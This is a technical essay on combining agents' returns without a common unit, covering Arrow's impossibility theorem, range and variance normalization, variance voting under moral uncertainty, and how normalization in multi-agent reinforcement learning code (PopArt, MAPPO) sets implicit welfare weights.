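The ranking of x and y can therefore depend only on which agents prefer x and which prefer y. A rule that ranks y above x in the running example must also do so when x gives (1000, 0) and y gives (0, 1), even though choosing y over x loses A 1000 and gains B only 1. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) explains that, with invariance, IIA for numbers implies IIA for rankings, so Arrow's original theorem applies.

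The two transformations above turn A's return of 1 under z into −1.25 and −1,250, but in both cases A's loss from y to z is still 1.25 times its loss from x to y. Every positive affine transformation preserves this ratio, which a ranking doesn't contain. Roberts briefly explains that cardinal utilities still don't help because comparing an agent's utility differences involves at least three options, and IIA admits only two.

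### From rankings to a dictator

In the running example, A prefers x to y and B prefers y to x. If the rule puts x above y, then by the two-option argument it must do so in every table where the two agents have these preferences.

In a table where A's order is x, y, z and B's is y, z, x, the rule puts x above y by assumption and y above z by Pareto, so by transitivity it puts x above z. A prefers x to z and B prefers z to x, so A prevails on this pair too. In a second table, A's order is z, x, y and B's is still y, z, x. Both agents prefer z to x, so the rule puts z above x. It still puts x above y by assumption, and therefore z above y. A prefers z to y and B prefers y to z, so A also prevails on y and z.

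Repeating these two steps extends A's control to every pair, in both directions. One more step of the same kind covers pairs where B is indifferent, so A is a dictator. If the rule had put y above x at the start, B would be the dictator by the same reasoning.

A tie between x and y doesn't avoid this. In the first of the two tables, x would tie with y and y would rank above z, so x would rank above z. A would then prevail on x and z, and by the same steps on x and y, which contradicts the tie.

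Expected returns have some structure that arbitrary numbers lack. If the agents can toss a coin between x and z, the toss must have the value (5.5, 4.5), the average of their returns from x and z. This restriction on the domain still leaves no room for a better rule. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, cite several proofs of this, beginning with Sen's, and give their own version for lotteries over options, with anonymity in place of non-dictatorship.

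### Three exits

A designer who ranks joint policies by applying a formula to returns whose scales are meaningless must therefore give up something. The table shows what some familiar rules give up.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Sum or minimum of the raw returns | Invariance, because it compares the agents' units or levels |
| Sum of range-normalized returns | IIA, because each agent's best and worst options affect every comparison |
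| Product of gains over a fixed reference outcome | IIA, because the reference outcome affects every comparison |
| Majority vote on each pair | Transitivity, because three agents can produce a cycle |
| One option above another only if all agents agree | Completeness |
| A's return alone | Non-dictatorship |

Few designers would choose a dictator or a cycle, which leaves three exits.

The first way around Arrow's result is to add comparability, and a little is enough. Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, explains that cardinal utilities without comparisons leave the result in place, but comparisons of who is better off than whom remove it, even if nobody can measure by how much, because the minimum rule then meets every condition. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising escape.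 *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) admits only profiles whose utilities are comparable in a sense it defines, and uses that definition to justify unit comparability. The difficulty with adding comparability is finding facts that make the comparisons true.

The second way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to relax IIA, so that preferences about other options can affect how two policies are ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes how little anyone has said in defence of IIA. Arrow illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the poll, arguing that preferences about the dead candidate should not affect the choice among the survivors. But a death removes an option without changing anyone's preferences, whereas IIA concerns a change in preferences. Peitler and Schlag separate the two ideas and use the term "menu independence" for the one about removing options.

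Arrow later argued that nobody can observe preferences about options that are not feasible. This argument is weak in a simulator, where a designer can estimate returns for any joint policy. It also doesn't justify ignoring z when comparing x with y in the running example, because z is feasible too. Ian Little objected in 1952 that when tastes change, the new ranking need not resemble the old one in any particular way. His objection is especially strong where a fixed environment supplies the only table. The more practical defence of IIA is that it prevents manipulation. Hall and colleagues warn that without it, an agent or a designer can change the ranking of two outcomes by changing only the costs at a third.

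Peitler and Schlag argue against IIA with an example by Pearce. Five children face two outcomes. Four of them prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. Peitler and Schlag add four outcomes that are conceivable but not available, in each of which one of the other children dies. One extra toy matters very little compared with a child's own death, so a sum that scales each child's utilities from worst to best favours y. They prove that weakening either IIA or menu independence in a particular way leads to such a range-normalized sum. The range covers all possible options if they weaken IIA, and only the available ones if they weaken menu independence.

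Pearce's example supports the first exit just as well. Anyone allowed to compare one child's toy with another child's life would choose y without the four extra outcomes. Those outcomes help only because the method gives each child's death the value zero and each child's best outcome the value one, which is already a comparison between children.

A smaller departure from IIA lets the ranking of two outcomes depend on only one other outcome. Hall and colleagues use a fixed benchmark, such as the service each agent receives when the system fails, and arrive at the Nash product, which multiplies the agents' gains over that benchmark. The resulting ranking doesn't depend on the unit of any agent's returns, and because gains are measured from the benchmark, it doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero either.

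The third exit is to leave some pairs unranked. Unanimity alone leaves every pair among x, y and z unranked, because A and B rank them in opposite orders. This exit is therefore more useful to someone who knows at least roughly how A's gains compare with B's.

An unranked pair is different from a tie. Suppose a fourth joint policy gives (5, 4). Both agents prefer y to it, but they disagree about how it compares with x. If the designer records every disagreement as a tie, x ties with both y and the fourth policy, although y ranks above the fourth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that allows such intransitive ties and keeps Arrow's other conditions is an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, some group of agents decides the ranking whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any ranking that goes against its own preference. Recording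 every disagreement as a tie produces the oligarchy that includes every agent.

### Are comparisons between agents necessary?

Arrow presented his theorem in 1951 as showing that, without interpersonal comparisons, every generally applicable method is either imposed from outside or dictatorial. By the 1970s several theorists treated this as the main lesson of their field. Many theorists now reject that view. In a 2004 survey, Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond argued that giving up IIA may be the most promising way around the theorem and that comparable utilities are welcome but not essential. Their argument relies on rules such as the range-normalized sum and the Borda count, in which each agent gives an option one point for every option the agent ranks below it. Neither rule assumes that the agents' utilities are comparable, and each violates only one of Arrow's conditions, IIA.

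Baccelli accepts that these examples refute the claim as Arrow made it, but argues that they involve comparisons of another kind. In the running example, A's returns range from 1 to 10 and B's from 2 to 7. If y replaces x, A loses 4/9 of its range and B gains 3/5 of its own. B's share remains larger under every separate rescaling of their returns, so this comparison between the two agents is meaningful even though their returns have no common unit or zero. A range-normalized sum ranks y above x because of this comparison.

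The standard definitions support this reading. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, define the usable information in a profile as whatever all equivalent profiles have in common. The comparison of shares meets this definition, although the usual name for this case, cardinal non-comparability, suggests that no such comparison exists. IIA prevents a rule from using the comparison to rank x against y, because both ranges depend on returns at z. Relaxing IIA is therefore a way to allow comparisons between agents. The Borda count makes a similar comparison using positions in a ranking, which Baccelli classes as personal data other than welfare.

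A rule can keep both IIA and separate units if every agent's zero is fixed. A's 10 and 6 can then become 5 and 3, but not 1 and 0, because their ratio must stay the same. Going from x to y multiplies A's return by 0.6 and B's by 2.5. The product of these factors is 1.5, so y has the higher Nash product. This comparison uses only the returns from x and y, as IIA requires. Baccelli points out that, for positive returns, products of this kind meet all of Arrow's conditions, so the choice isn't simply between IIA and non-comparability, but also depends on how precisely each agent's own return can be measured.

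Fleurbaey and Hammond had anticipated a weaker claim, that social choice requires comparisons of something. They doubted that it was very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that a dictatorship compares only names, and that the non-dictatorship condition already rules this out. He also gives the weaker claim more substance by applying the two-option argument to normalized returns.

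Suppose a designer rescales A's returns at x and y to 1 and 5/9, and B's to 0 and 3/5, but still treats the numbers as not comparable between agents. Transforming each agent's numbers separately can then turn A's pair into 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0, so only the order remains. Baccelli proves that this restores Arrow's original condition, so Arrow's impossibility result applies again. A normalized sum avoids this only by treating A's whole range as equal to B's. The proof covers rules that select a particular numerical version of each agent's utilities and rank any two options by those numbers. This includes most rules in the literature but not some based on market equilibria, although Baccelli expects the main conclusions to extend to them.

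Blackorby and Bossert's preference for comparable utilities and Fleurbaey and Hammond's preference for giving up IIA are therefore more similar than they look, because both require a designer to defend a comparison between agents. Showing that the comparison is meaningful is only part of that defence. Suppose A's range runs from a completed delivery to a crash, while B's runs from arriving on time to arriving a minute late. It may still be true that B gains 3/5 of its range while A loses 4/9 of its own, but this is a poor reason to prefer y.

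## Normalizing by range or by variance

A designer who wants to add agents' returns but has no common unit can construct one from the returns themselves. Range normalization rescales each agent's returns so that its worst outcome in a stated set of joint policies is 0 and its best is 1. Variance normalization rescales each agent's returns to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the set. Both methods remove the original designers' arbitrary choices of unit and zero without changing how any agent ranks the joint policies.

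Range normalization turns a return J into (J − min) / (max − min), and variance normalization turns it into (J − mean) / SD, where SD is the standard deviation. Only the divisors affect how the sums rank, because the subtracted terms are constants. If two agents' returns A and B are divided by s and t, the sums rank the same as A + kB with k = s/t, so one unit of B counts as much as k units of A. An agent whose returns vary more therefore gets less weight per unit.

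### The running example with and without w

Over x, y and z, A's returns span 9 units and B's span 5, so range normalization gives k = 9/5. Variance normalization uses the squared deviations from each agent's mean, which is 17/3 for A and 14/3 for B. These deviations add up to 122/3 for A and 38/3 for B, so k is the square root of 122/38, or about 1.79. Both methods pick y, because y has the highest sum whenever k lies between 4/3 and 5/2.

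Suppose we add a fourth joint policy, w = (0, −20), which both agents like least. A's range grows from 9 to 10 and B's from 5 to 27, so k falls to 10/27, or about 0.37. The standard deviations become 4.02 and 10.83, and their ratio is also about 0.37, so both methods now pick x.

| Joint policy | Range, without w | Variance, without w | Range, with w | Variance, with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.00 | −0.12 | **1.81** | **1.75** |
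| y | **1.16** | **0.25** | 1.53 | 1.04 |
| z | 1.00 | −0.13 | 1.10 | −0.02 |
| w | – | – | 0.00 | −2.76 |

Nobody wants w, and the returns under x and y are the same as before. B loses influence because w is worse for B than for A. The result can reverse even if w is not disastrous. Under range normalization, x wins as soon as w gives B less than −0.5, and under variance normalization the threshold is about −1.

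### Axioms for the range

Economists call the sum of range-normalized utilities relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only rule for combining preferences over lotteries that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Their main change was to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives by dropping the requirement that the group's ranking ignore the strength of agents' preferences.

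In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) derive the same rule more simply. They start from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if the agents and the group all follow expected utility theory, and the group's preference satisfies the Pareto condition, then the group maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Even if each utility is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the weights can still depend on what everyone prefers. A planner could give less weight to an agent with bad taste, or more to an agent whose preferences are unusual.

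Three further axioms remove this freedom:

- Separability makes the trade-off between two agents depend only on those two agents' preferences. This rules out extra weight for being unusual.
- Invariance concerns redundant options, which every agent considers equivalent to some lottery over the other options. If agents change their minds only about redundant options, the trade-offs must stay the same. With enough options, this makes each agent's weight a constant.
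- Anonymity makes the constants equal.

Invariance is much weaker than IIA, which treats every option outside the pair being compared as irrelevant. It is also the axiom that gives the extremes their special role. A uniquely best option cannot be redundant, because no lottery over worse options is as good. Adding a coin toss between x and z therefore does not change either agent's range, though it slightly changes their standard deviations. Anyone who thinks intermediate options should affect an agent's weight has a reason to reject invariance.

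Peitler and Schlag use a similar idea in their weakened versions of IIA and menu independence. They call an option "comparable" to a set if each agent likes it exactly as much as some lottery over the set. Under the weakened axioms, only comparable options have to be irrelevant. A policy that gave (10, 7) would be comparable to x, y and z, because A likes it as much as x and B likes it as much as z, so adding it could not change how x and y rank. Policy w is worse than every other policy for both agents, so under these axioms adding it can change the ranking.

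Their theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n agents, or eight for two agents. With fewer than 2n + 1 options, the axioms also allow other rules, so three or four joint policies are too few for the theorem to single out y, but a real environment usually has far more.

A different argument does reach y from the three policies alone. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. An agent values each lottery the same as some gamble between the agent's best and worst options. The strength of its preference between two lotteries is the difference between the chances of the best option in the two matching gambles. Their impartiality axiom says that if only two agents disagree about a pair of lotteries, and their opposing preferences are equally strong, the group should be indifferent.

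Going from z to x takes A from its worst option to its best and B from its best to its worst. These preferences are equally strong, so x and z tie. By expected utility theory, a fair coin toss between x and z ties with both. The toss is worth (5.5, 4.5), and y is better for both agents at (6, 5), so y ranks above x and z.

The argument depends on accepting that a full range is worth the same for both agents. Karni and Weymark say openly that this is a normative judgment, which treats individuals as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. (*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* derives relative utilitarianism as a sum in one particular common unit, but other units are possible too.)

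### Equal say and the variance

The main defence of variance normalization comes from work on moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is true may want to weight each theory's verdict by the theory's probability, but the theories' scales have no common unit. This is formally the same problem as adding agents' returns. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) propose a principle of equal say, under which equally credible theories should have equal influence on decisions.

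They argue that range normalization violates it. Suppose Sophie has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permissible and forbidden, and forbids lying. Range normalization makes one lie count as much as the whole difference between the utilitarian extremes, so Sophie is forbidden to lie to a murderer to save her family. Even a credence of 0.000001 percent in the absolutist theory would forbid the lie. Range normalization gives more influence to a function whose values fall in two clusters than to one with the same range but only a few outliers.

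Their first formal argument for variance uses distance. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by the distance from its list of values to the nearest list of equal values. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation. In the running example, the distances are √(122/3), or 6.4, for A and √(38/3), or 3.6, for B, and their ratio is again 1.79.

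Other kinds of distance lead to other normalizations. Equal say requires equal ranges if the distance between two lists is the largest single difference between them, and equal average deviations from the median if it is the sum of the differences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they don't think this argument is enough by itself.

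Their second argument uses the idea of voting power from the theory of elections. If someone adds a tiny amount of weight to one theory without knowing what the other theories favour, the chance that this reverses the choice between two options is proportional to the difference between the options according to that theory. If only the number of reversals matters, equal say requires equal average differences between pairs of options. But some reversals are also bigger improvements than others by the theory's own standard, and the size of the improvement is again the difference between the two options. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the square of the difference. Averaging the squares over all pairs gives a multiple of the variance.

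The four measures barely differ in the running example, and all of them switch from y to x when w is added:

| Measure of spread | k from x, y, z | k with w |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.80 | 0.37 |
| Standard deviation | 1.79 | 0.37 |
| Average deviation from the median | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| Average difference between pairs | 1.80 | 0.42 |

The voting argument assumes we don't know how the other theories rank the options. That assumption is reasonable when choosing a rule for all cases, but less so for a designer who already has every agent's returns and can calculate which agents will decide the outcome. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with the same three philosophers, says that in a certain sense the search for a principled normalization failed.

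Equal say also depends on how a system is divided into agents. Suppose a designer splits B into two agents that each collect half of B's reward. Each policy's raw sum stays the same, but range normalization rescales each half to a full range. B's interests then count twice, k rises from 9/5 to 18/5, and z wins. In moral uncertainty, dividing a theory's credence between its variants prevents this double counting. A designer who normalizes agents' returns needs similar weights, which the normalization doesn't provide.

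### Practical reasons and unequal stakes

Computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods often assume normalized utilities without much discussion. In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz (2019) collects seven reasons for normalizing. Many of the papers Aziz discusses use a unit-sum scale, on which each agent's utilities for all the items add up to one, but most of the reasons apply equally to normalizing by range.

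Some of the reasons for normalizing restate what it does. It makes the result independent of each agent's scale, measures an agent's outcome as a fraction of the best it could get, and gives each voter something like one vote. Another reason is that a utility between 0 and 1 can represent how certain an agent is to like an item, though that would be an odd way to interpret a robot's return.

The strategic reason is more substantial. If a system adds up reported utilities, an agent can win every item by reporting enormous numbers. Normalization prevents this, but a designer can still manipulate the result by shrinking an agent's reported range. In the example with w, B's designer could cap B's penalties so that w appears to give B a return of 2 instead of −20. B's range would shrink from 27 to 5, k would rise from 0.37 to 2, and y would replace x. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states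 that no normalization that respects Pareto and avoids dictatorship is immune to lying.

Aziz's other two reasons concern guarantees. When utilities are unbounded, an algorithm is unlikely to be able to guarantee a decent fraction of the maximum welfare, so researchers normalize to make their theorems possible. Aziz calls this somewhat self-serving, but derives a better guarantee from normalization. Suppose an outcome achieves a fraction α of the maximum normalized sum. Then no other outcome's utilities, multiplied by α, are at least as high as the first outcome's for every agent and higher for at least one. Rescaling any agent's utilities doesn't change this.

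The proof works for any positive weights, though. If α times another outcome's utilities exceeded this outcome's for every agent, α times the other's weighted sum would also exceed this one's. An outcome whose raw sum is near the maximum therefore has the same property, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer the weights that normalization produces.

None of these reasons shows that equal ranges represent equal stakes. Suppose the returns in the running example are parcels that are equally valuable whoever delivers them. Then x results in 12 deliveries and y in 11, but range normalization still selects y. It would do the same if each parcel B delivers were worth a thousandth of each parcel A delivers.

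In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if a person's welfare consists only in how far their preferences are satisfied, then the 0–1 scale is the only correct way to compare people. At the bottom of both rankings, neither person's preferences are satisfied at all, so neither can have less satisfaction than the other. But the scale implausibly ranks someone who can vividly imagine bliss as worse off than someone who can't, because the top of the first person's scale is higher. Hausman took this as a reason to reject the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction.

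Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the 0–1 scale fail. She adds that his demand for ethically acceptable comparisons would also count against other plausible conceptions of the good. Even if Hausman is right, his argument gives little support to normalizing rewards, because it applies only where a number measures only preference satisfaction, and a reward that contains training bonuses does not.

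A designer can still defend normalization as a fair way to share influence when nobody knows the true stakes, or as a deliberate limit on the influence of an agent with enormous stakes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish both aims from the stronger claim that normalization shows how theories or people really compare. They disagree among themselves about whether the idea of giving each an equal say supports that claim.

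### Variance voting in a reinforcement learning agent

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) is an early test of variance normalization in reinforcement learning. One agent acts, and each of several moral theories has its own reward function for the agent's actions. The paper's principle of proportional say gives every theory the same voting budget, makes each vote use the same amount of that budget for every theory, and then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

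Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return by theory i's standards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the compromise policy. Let μᵢ(s) be the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over the m available actions, and let Cᵢ be the credence in theory i. Variance voting takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

where

σᵢ² = E[ (1/m) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))² ]

The expectation is over the states the agent visits under the policy, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula by giving each theory an equal voting budget. They require each theory's votes to be a rescaled version of its Q-values, deduct the square of each vote from the theory's budget, and let each theory use its whole budget. The derivation assumes a fixed sequence of states, although in practice the agent's actions affect which states come next.

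Ecoffet and Lehman's test environments are small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian reward function counts everyone harmed, while the deontological one counts only those whom the agent itself harms. When Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied the deontological rewards by ten, the agent's choices changed under a credence-weighted sum of raw rewards but not under variance voting.

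Another method, Nash voting, treats each theory as a learning agent that decides how to spend its votes. In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, however large X was. When the problem included a third option that was no theory's favourite but a reasonable compromise, Nash voting almost never chose it. The outcome of variance voting depended on X, and it was the compromise when the credences were similar.

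But variance voting failed when they added a "doomsday" action:

| Theory | Divert (hit 1) | Do nothing (hit X) | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontological | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent never chose doomsday, yet in many cases having that option made it do nothing instead of diverting the trolley. A simplified calculation treats the problem as one decision, with X spread evenly from 1 to 10 as in training. Without doomsday, the standard deviations are about 2.6 for the utilitarian theory and 0.5 for the deontological one, and at equal credence the agent diverts the trolley once X exceeds about 6. With doomsday, the standard deviations are about 140 and 4.5, and X would have to exceed about 32.

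Ecoffet and Lehman explain that both theories now use some of their influence to oppose doomsday, but the utilitarian theory uses more. This influence is wasted, since the theories already agree that doomsday is bad. Nash voting avoided the problem because the theories could save their votes for the options they disagreed about.

These experiments clearly demonstrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how often it matters. They test two theories in tiny environments, with one training run per variant, and the results are maps of which action the agent chose at different credences and values of X.

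Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) later took up the same problem in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, without running experiments. In their example, a firefighting robot has 99 percent credence in a utilitarian theory that rates two actions −1 and −2, and 1 percent in a deontological theory that rates them −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted sums are −100.99 and −11.98, so the second action scores higher even though only the deontological theory prefers it.

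Normalization would prevent this, but Szabo and colleagues argue that the difference in magnitude should be kept because it represents how strong the obligations are. They assume that the theories already share a scale, and they propose a trimmed mean or a median to limit extreme values. Their objection to normalization therefore applies only where the original numbers are comparable. For separately designed rewards, a factor of 10,000 may only be a difference in units.

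### Which set of joint policies

Since w can change k from 1.8 to 0.37, a normalization is incomplete until the designer specifies which joint policies count. Peitler and Schlag criticize one earlier theory because it lets the planner get nearly any result by choosing this set. Their own axioms fix the set as either the available options or all possible ones.

If the designer normalizes over only the options under consideration and there are just two, they tie whenever two equally weighted agents disagree about them, however much is at stake for either agent. With only x and y, for example, A's range is 4 and B's is 3, so k is 4/3 and the two policies tie. With more agents or unequal weights, the rule becomes a weighted majority vote, which can produce cycles.

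Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories. Their rankings, from best to worst, are c, b, a for the first theory, a, c, b for the second and b, a, c for the third. Option b beats a with 0.7 of the credence, c beats b with 0.7, and a beats c with 0.6, so the pairwise choices form a cycle. They therefore prefer to equalize the expected variance over all the decisions someone might face, which also allows a decision to matter more to one theory than to another.

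Using all joint policies avoids such cycles, but the full set often includes policies in which the agents only obstruct each other. An agent's range then depends on how badly the others could sabotage it. B's return would get less weight because A could trap B in a corner, even if no sensible joint policy involved this. Hausman's scale is wider still, since it covers everything a person has conceived of, feasible or not.

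Finding the extremes over all joint policies also takes a lot of computation. To find A's best return, a designer can treat all the agents as a single controller and maximize A's reward alone. To find A's worst return, the designer can repeat the calculation with the sign of the reward reversed. For n agents this means solving 2n optimization problems, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with n. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions at every step. An imperfect search usually underestimates the range, and in the running example the choice between x and y depends on whether the search finds w.

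The variance is easier to estimate from a sample than the range, but normalizing by it requires deciding how much each policy counts. Suppose x, y and z have equal weights and w has a smaller one. Variance normalization picks x if w has more than about 0.6 percent of the total weight, and y if it has less. Range normalization picks x whenever w is in the set. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest weighting options by the decision-maker's prior probabilities, before any evidence. A simulator has no obvious equivalent of these probabilities. A designer could sample random policies, but in a task that needs coordination nearly all of them may fail, and the variance would mostly reflect differences among failures.

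Restricting the set to Pareto-efficient policies removes w, since all three others are better for both agents. But the problem would return if w gave A a return of 11 instead of 0, because w would then be A's favourite and therefore efficient. A's range would be 10 and B's 27, so k would again be 10/27 and x would win. Ecoffet and Lehman make the same point about doomsday. Excluding it because no theory favours it stops working as soon as one theory does, even if that theory has a tiny credence.

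The extremes on the efficient frontier are easy to find for two agents, A and B, because B's worst efficient return is the best it can get when A gets its maximum. With three or more agents, an agent's worst efficient return may occur at a compromise between the others, so the designer may have to search the whole frontier.

The choice that takes the least computation is to use the policies or states that occur during training, as variance voting does. Training algorithms that standardize rewards do something similar. The set then depends on the learning algorithm, and k both affects the policy and depends on it. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an environment where the policy never settles. Two theories favor different first actions, and whichever action the policy takes leads to a state that raises the variance of the theory that favors it. That theory loses weight, so the policy switches to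 the other action, and the same thing happens in reverse. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a method able to learn a random mixture of the two actions would settle, but they didn't test one.

### Does IIA matter when the environment is fixed?

All these normalizations violate IIA, but it is less clear whether a designer should care. IIA concerns changes from one table of returns to another, but a fixed environment with fixed reward functions has only one table. Karni and Weymark's argument for y uses only that table, so it needs no condition relating different tables.

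The returns under other policies can also be informative, because without a common unit, the returns under x and y show only which of the two each agent prefers. Dhillon and Mertens begin with an older argument that IIA must fail if comparisons between people have to rest on their preferences alone, because saying that someone strongly prefers x to y requires comparing both with something else.

Fixing the environment doesn't remove the difficulty with w, because the designer still has to choose a set, and two reasonable choices lead to different results. The doomsday experiment is an example. Ecoffet and Lehman describe it as a violation of IIA, which they define in terms of adding an action. In Peitler and Schlag's terms, adding an action tests menu independence. The experiment would test IIA if doomsday had always been possible and a designer changed its reward from −10 to −300.

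Most environments change during development as designers fix bugs, add actions and adjust penalties. If B's designer increases the penalty for a crash that no trained policy ever causes, range normalization over all joint policies gives B less weight in every comparison. The designer probably wanted B to be more careful, not to make its deliveries count for less. Two research groups that use different crash penalties could also rank the same pair of policies differently, even though both report normalized welfare.

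The violation therefore does little harm if the same policy wins for every reasonable set. In the running example, y wins for any k between 4/3 and 5/2, so a designer can check whether all the plausible sets give a value in this interval. The sets with and without w do not both give such a value, so the designer has to argue that B's possible loss of 20 is or is not a good reason to give B's other gains less weight.

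## Normalization inside multi-agent training algorithms

Variance voting divides by standard deviations to share influence between reward functions. Most training code does so because neural networks learn badly when the numbers they must predict are very large, very small or changing quickly. Programmers call both operations normalization, and the code can look the same. Some normalization only helps a learner fit its targets, but some changes the exchange rate k between the agents' returns, often without anyone having chosen k.

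### PopArt and the value network

Many algorithms train a value network alongside the policy to predict the return an agent will collect from the current state. The advantage is the return the agent collected minus this prediction. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

The returns to predict can differ enormously in size. As van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, rewards in the Atari game Pong are 1 or −1, but eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600. An earlier system cut every reward to the range from −1 to 1. An agent trained this way maximizes how often it is rewarded instead of how much, and this can lead to different behaviour. Their alternative, PopArt, leaves the rewards alone and rescales only the prediction targets. For each new target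 Y, it takes three steps:

1. It moves a running mean μ a fraction β of the way towards Y, and a running mean square ν the same fraction of the way towards Y². The running deviation is σ = √(ν − μ²).
2. It corrects the network's last layer. If the network's output is n, its prediction in the original units is σn + μ, so new values μ′ and σ′ would change every prediction. Multiplying the last layer's weights by σ/σ′ and replacing its constant term b with (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′ cancels this change exactly.
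3. It trains the network towards the normalized target (Y − μ′)/σ′.

For example, with μ = 4 and σ = 2, an output of 1 stands for a predicted return of 6. If μ rises to 5 and σ to 4, the same output would stand for 9. The correction changes the output to 0.25, which again stands for 6. With β = 0.0001, the normalized target lies between −100 and 100, whatever the rewards are.

MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for teams of agents, does something similar. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) train the value network on standardized targets, then convert its predictions back to the original units before computing advantages. Standardizing the targets was critical in a task where returns ranged from below −200 to 0, and it never hurt training in their experiments. MAPPO then normalizes the advantages as well. All the agents share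 one team reward, so neither step can favor one agent's reward over another's.

*Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method, which divides each prediction error by one number computed from the variance of the rewards, the size of the returns and how often episodes end. On 57 Atari games, this made little difference to an agent with one value output, probably because its optimizer already rescaled updates. But it greatly improved an agent with ten outputs on a shared network, because without scaling, the outputs with large errors had dominated the updates to that network.

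Researchers still use PopArt as a comparison method. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplies the rewards of a simple task by 1,000. A standard algorithm then scores 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it, where 1 is the best possible. But when the rewards are very small, both versions score close to zero.

### When dividing by σ changes the objective

The gradient of an agent's expected return, written ∇Jᵢ, is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises that return fastest. Training algorithms estimate it by multiplying each action's advantage by the gradient of the action's log-probability and averaging the results. If the code first divides agent i's advantages by σᵢ, it estimates ∇Jᵢ/σᵢ instead. (Subtracting a constant from the returns drops out of the expected update and only affects the noise.)

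Suppose A and B have separate parameters and each maximizes its own return. Dividing A's advantages by σ_A then changes the length of A's steps but not their direction. Best responses and equilibria stay the same, as with any change of unit. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that if each agent's returns are normalized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ordinary policy-gradient learning is unaffected by multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive factor or adding a constant to the reward at every step of a fixed-length episode. The proof doesn't cover the paper's own mechanism, in which agents also give each other incentives.

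Step sizes can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In the concert game, with payoffs of (4, 1) at Bach and (2, 2) at Stravinsky, if both players start by choosing at random and then follow the gradients of their own payoffs in small, equal steps, they end up at Bach. They reach Stravinsky only if the second player's steps are more than twice as large as the first's. When both choose at random, the first player's payoffs have exactly twice the standard deviation of the second's. Dividing each player's payoffs by their standard deviation therefore has the same effect as making the second player's steps exactly twice as large as the first's, and at that ratio chance decides which equilibrium they reach.

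Now suppose that A and B share their parameters, or that a single controller acts for both. The code adds their updates:

∇J_A/σ_A + ∇J_B/σ_B = (1/σ_A) ∇( J_A + (σ_A/σ_B) J_B )

The equality holds while the deviations are constant. The update is then the gradient of a weighted sum in which agent i has the welfare weight 1/σᵢ, so k = σ_A/σ_B. The same is true if the agents have separate parameters but all train on the sum of the normalized returns. If a controller samples x, y and z equally often, k is about 1.79. It therefore learns to prefer y, while the same code without the division would learn to prefer x. (Dividing each gradient by the agent's expected return instead of its deviation would give the gradient of the logarithm of the Nash product.)

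| What the code divides | Effect on what the group optimizes |
|---|---|
| Value targets, with predictions converted back | None |
| Each agent's own advantages, with separate parameters | None, though learning speeds change |
| Each agent's advantages, with shared parameters | Agent i gets the weight 1/σᵢ |
| The summed advantages, by one number for all the data | None |

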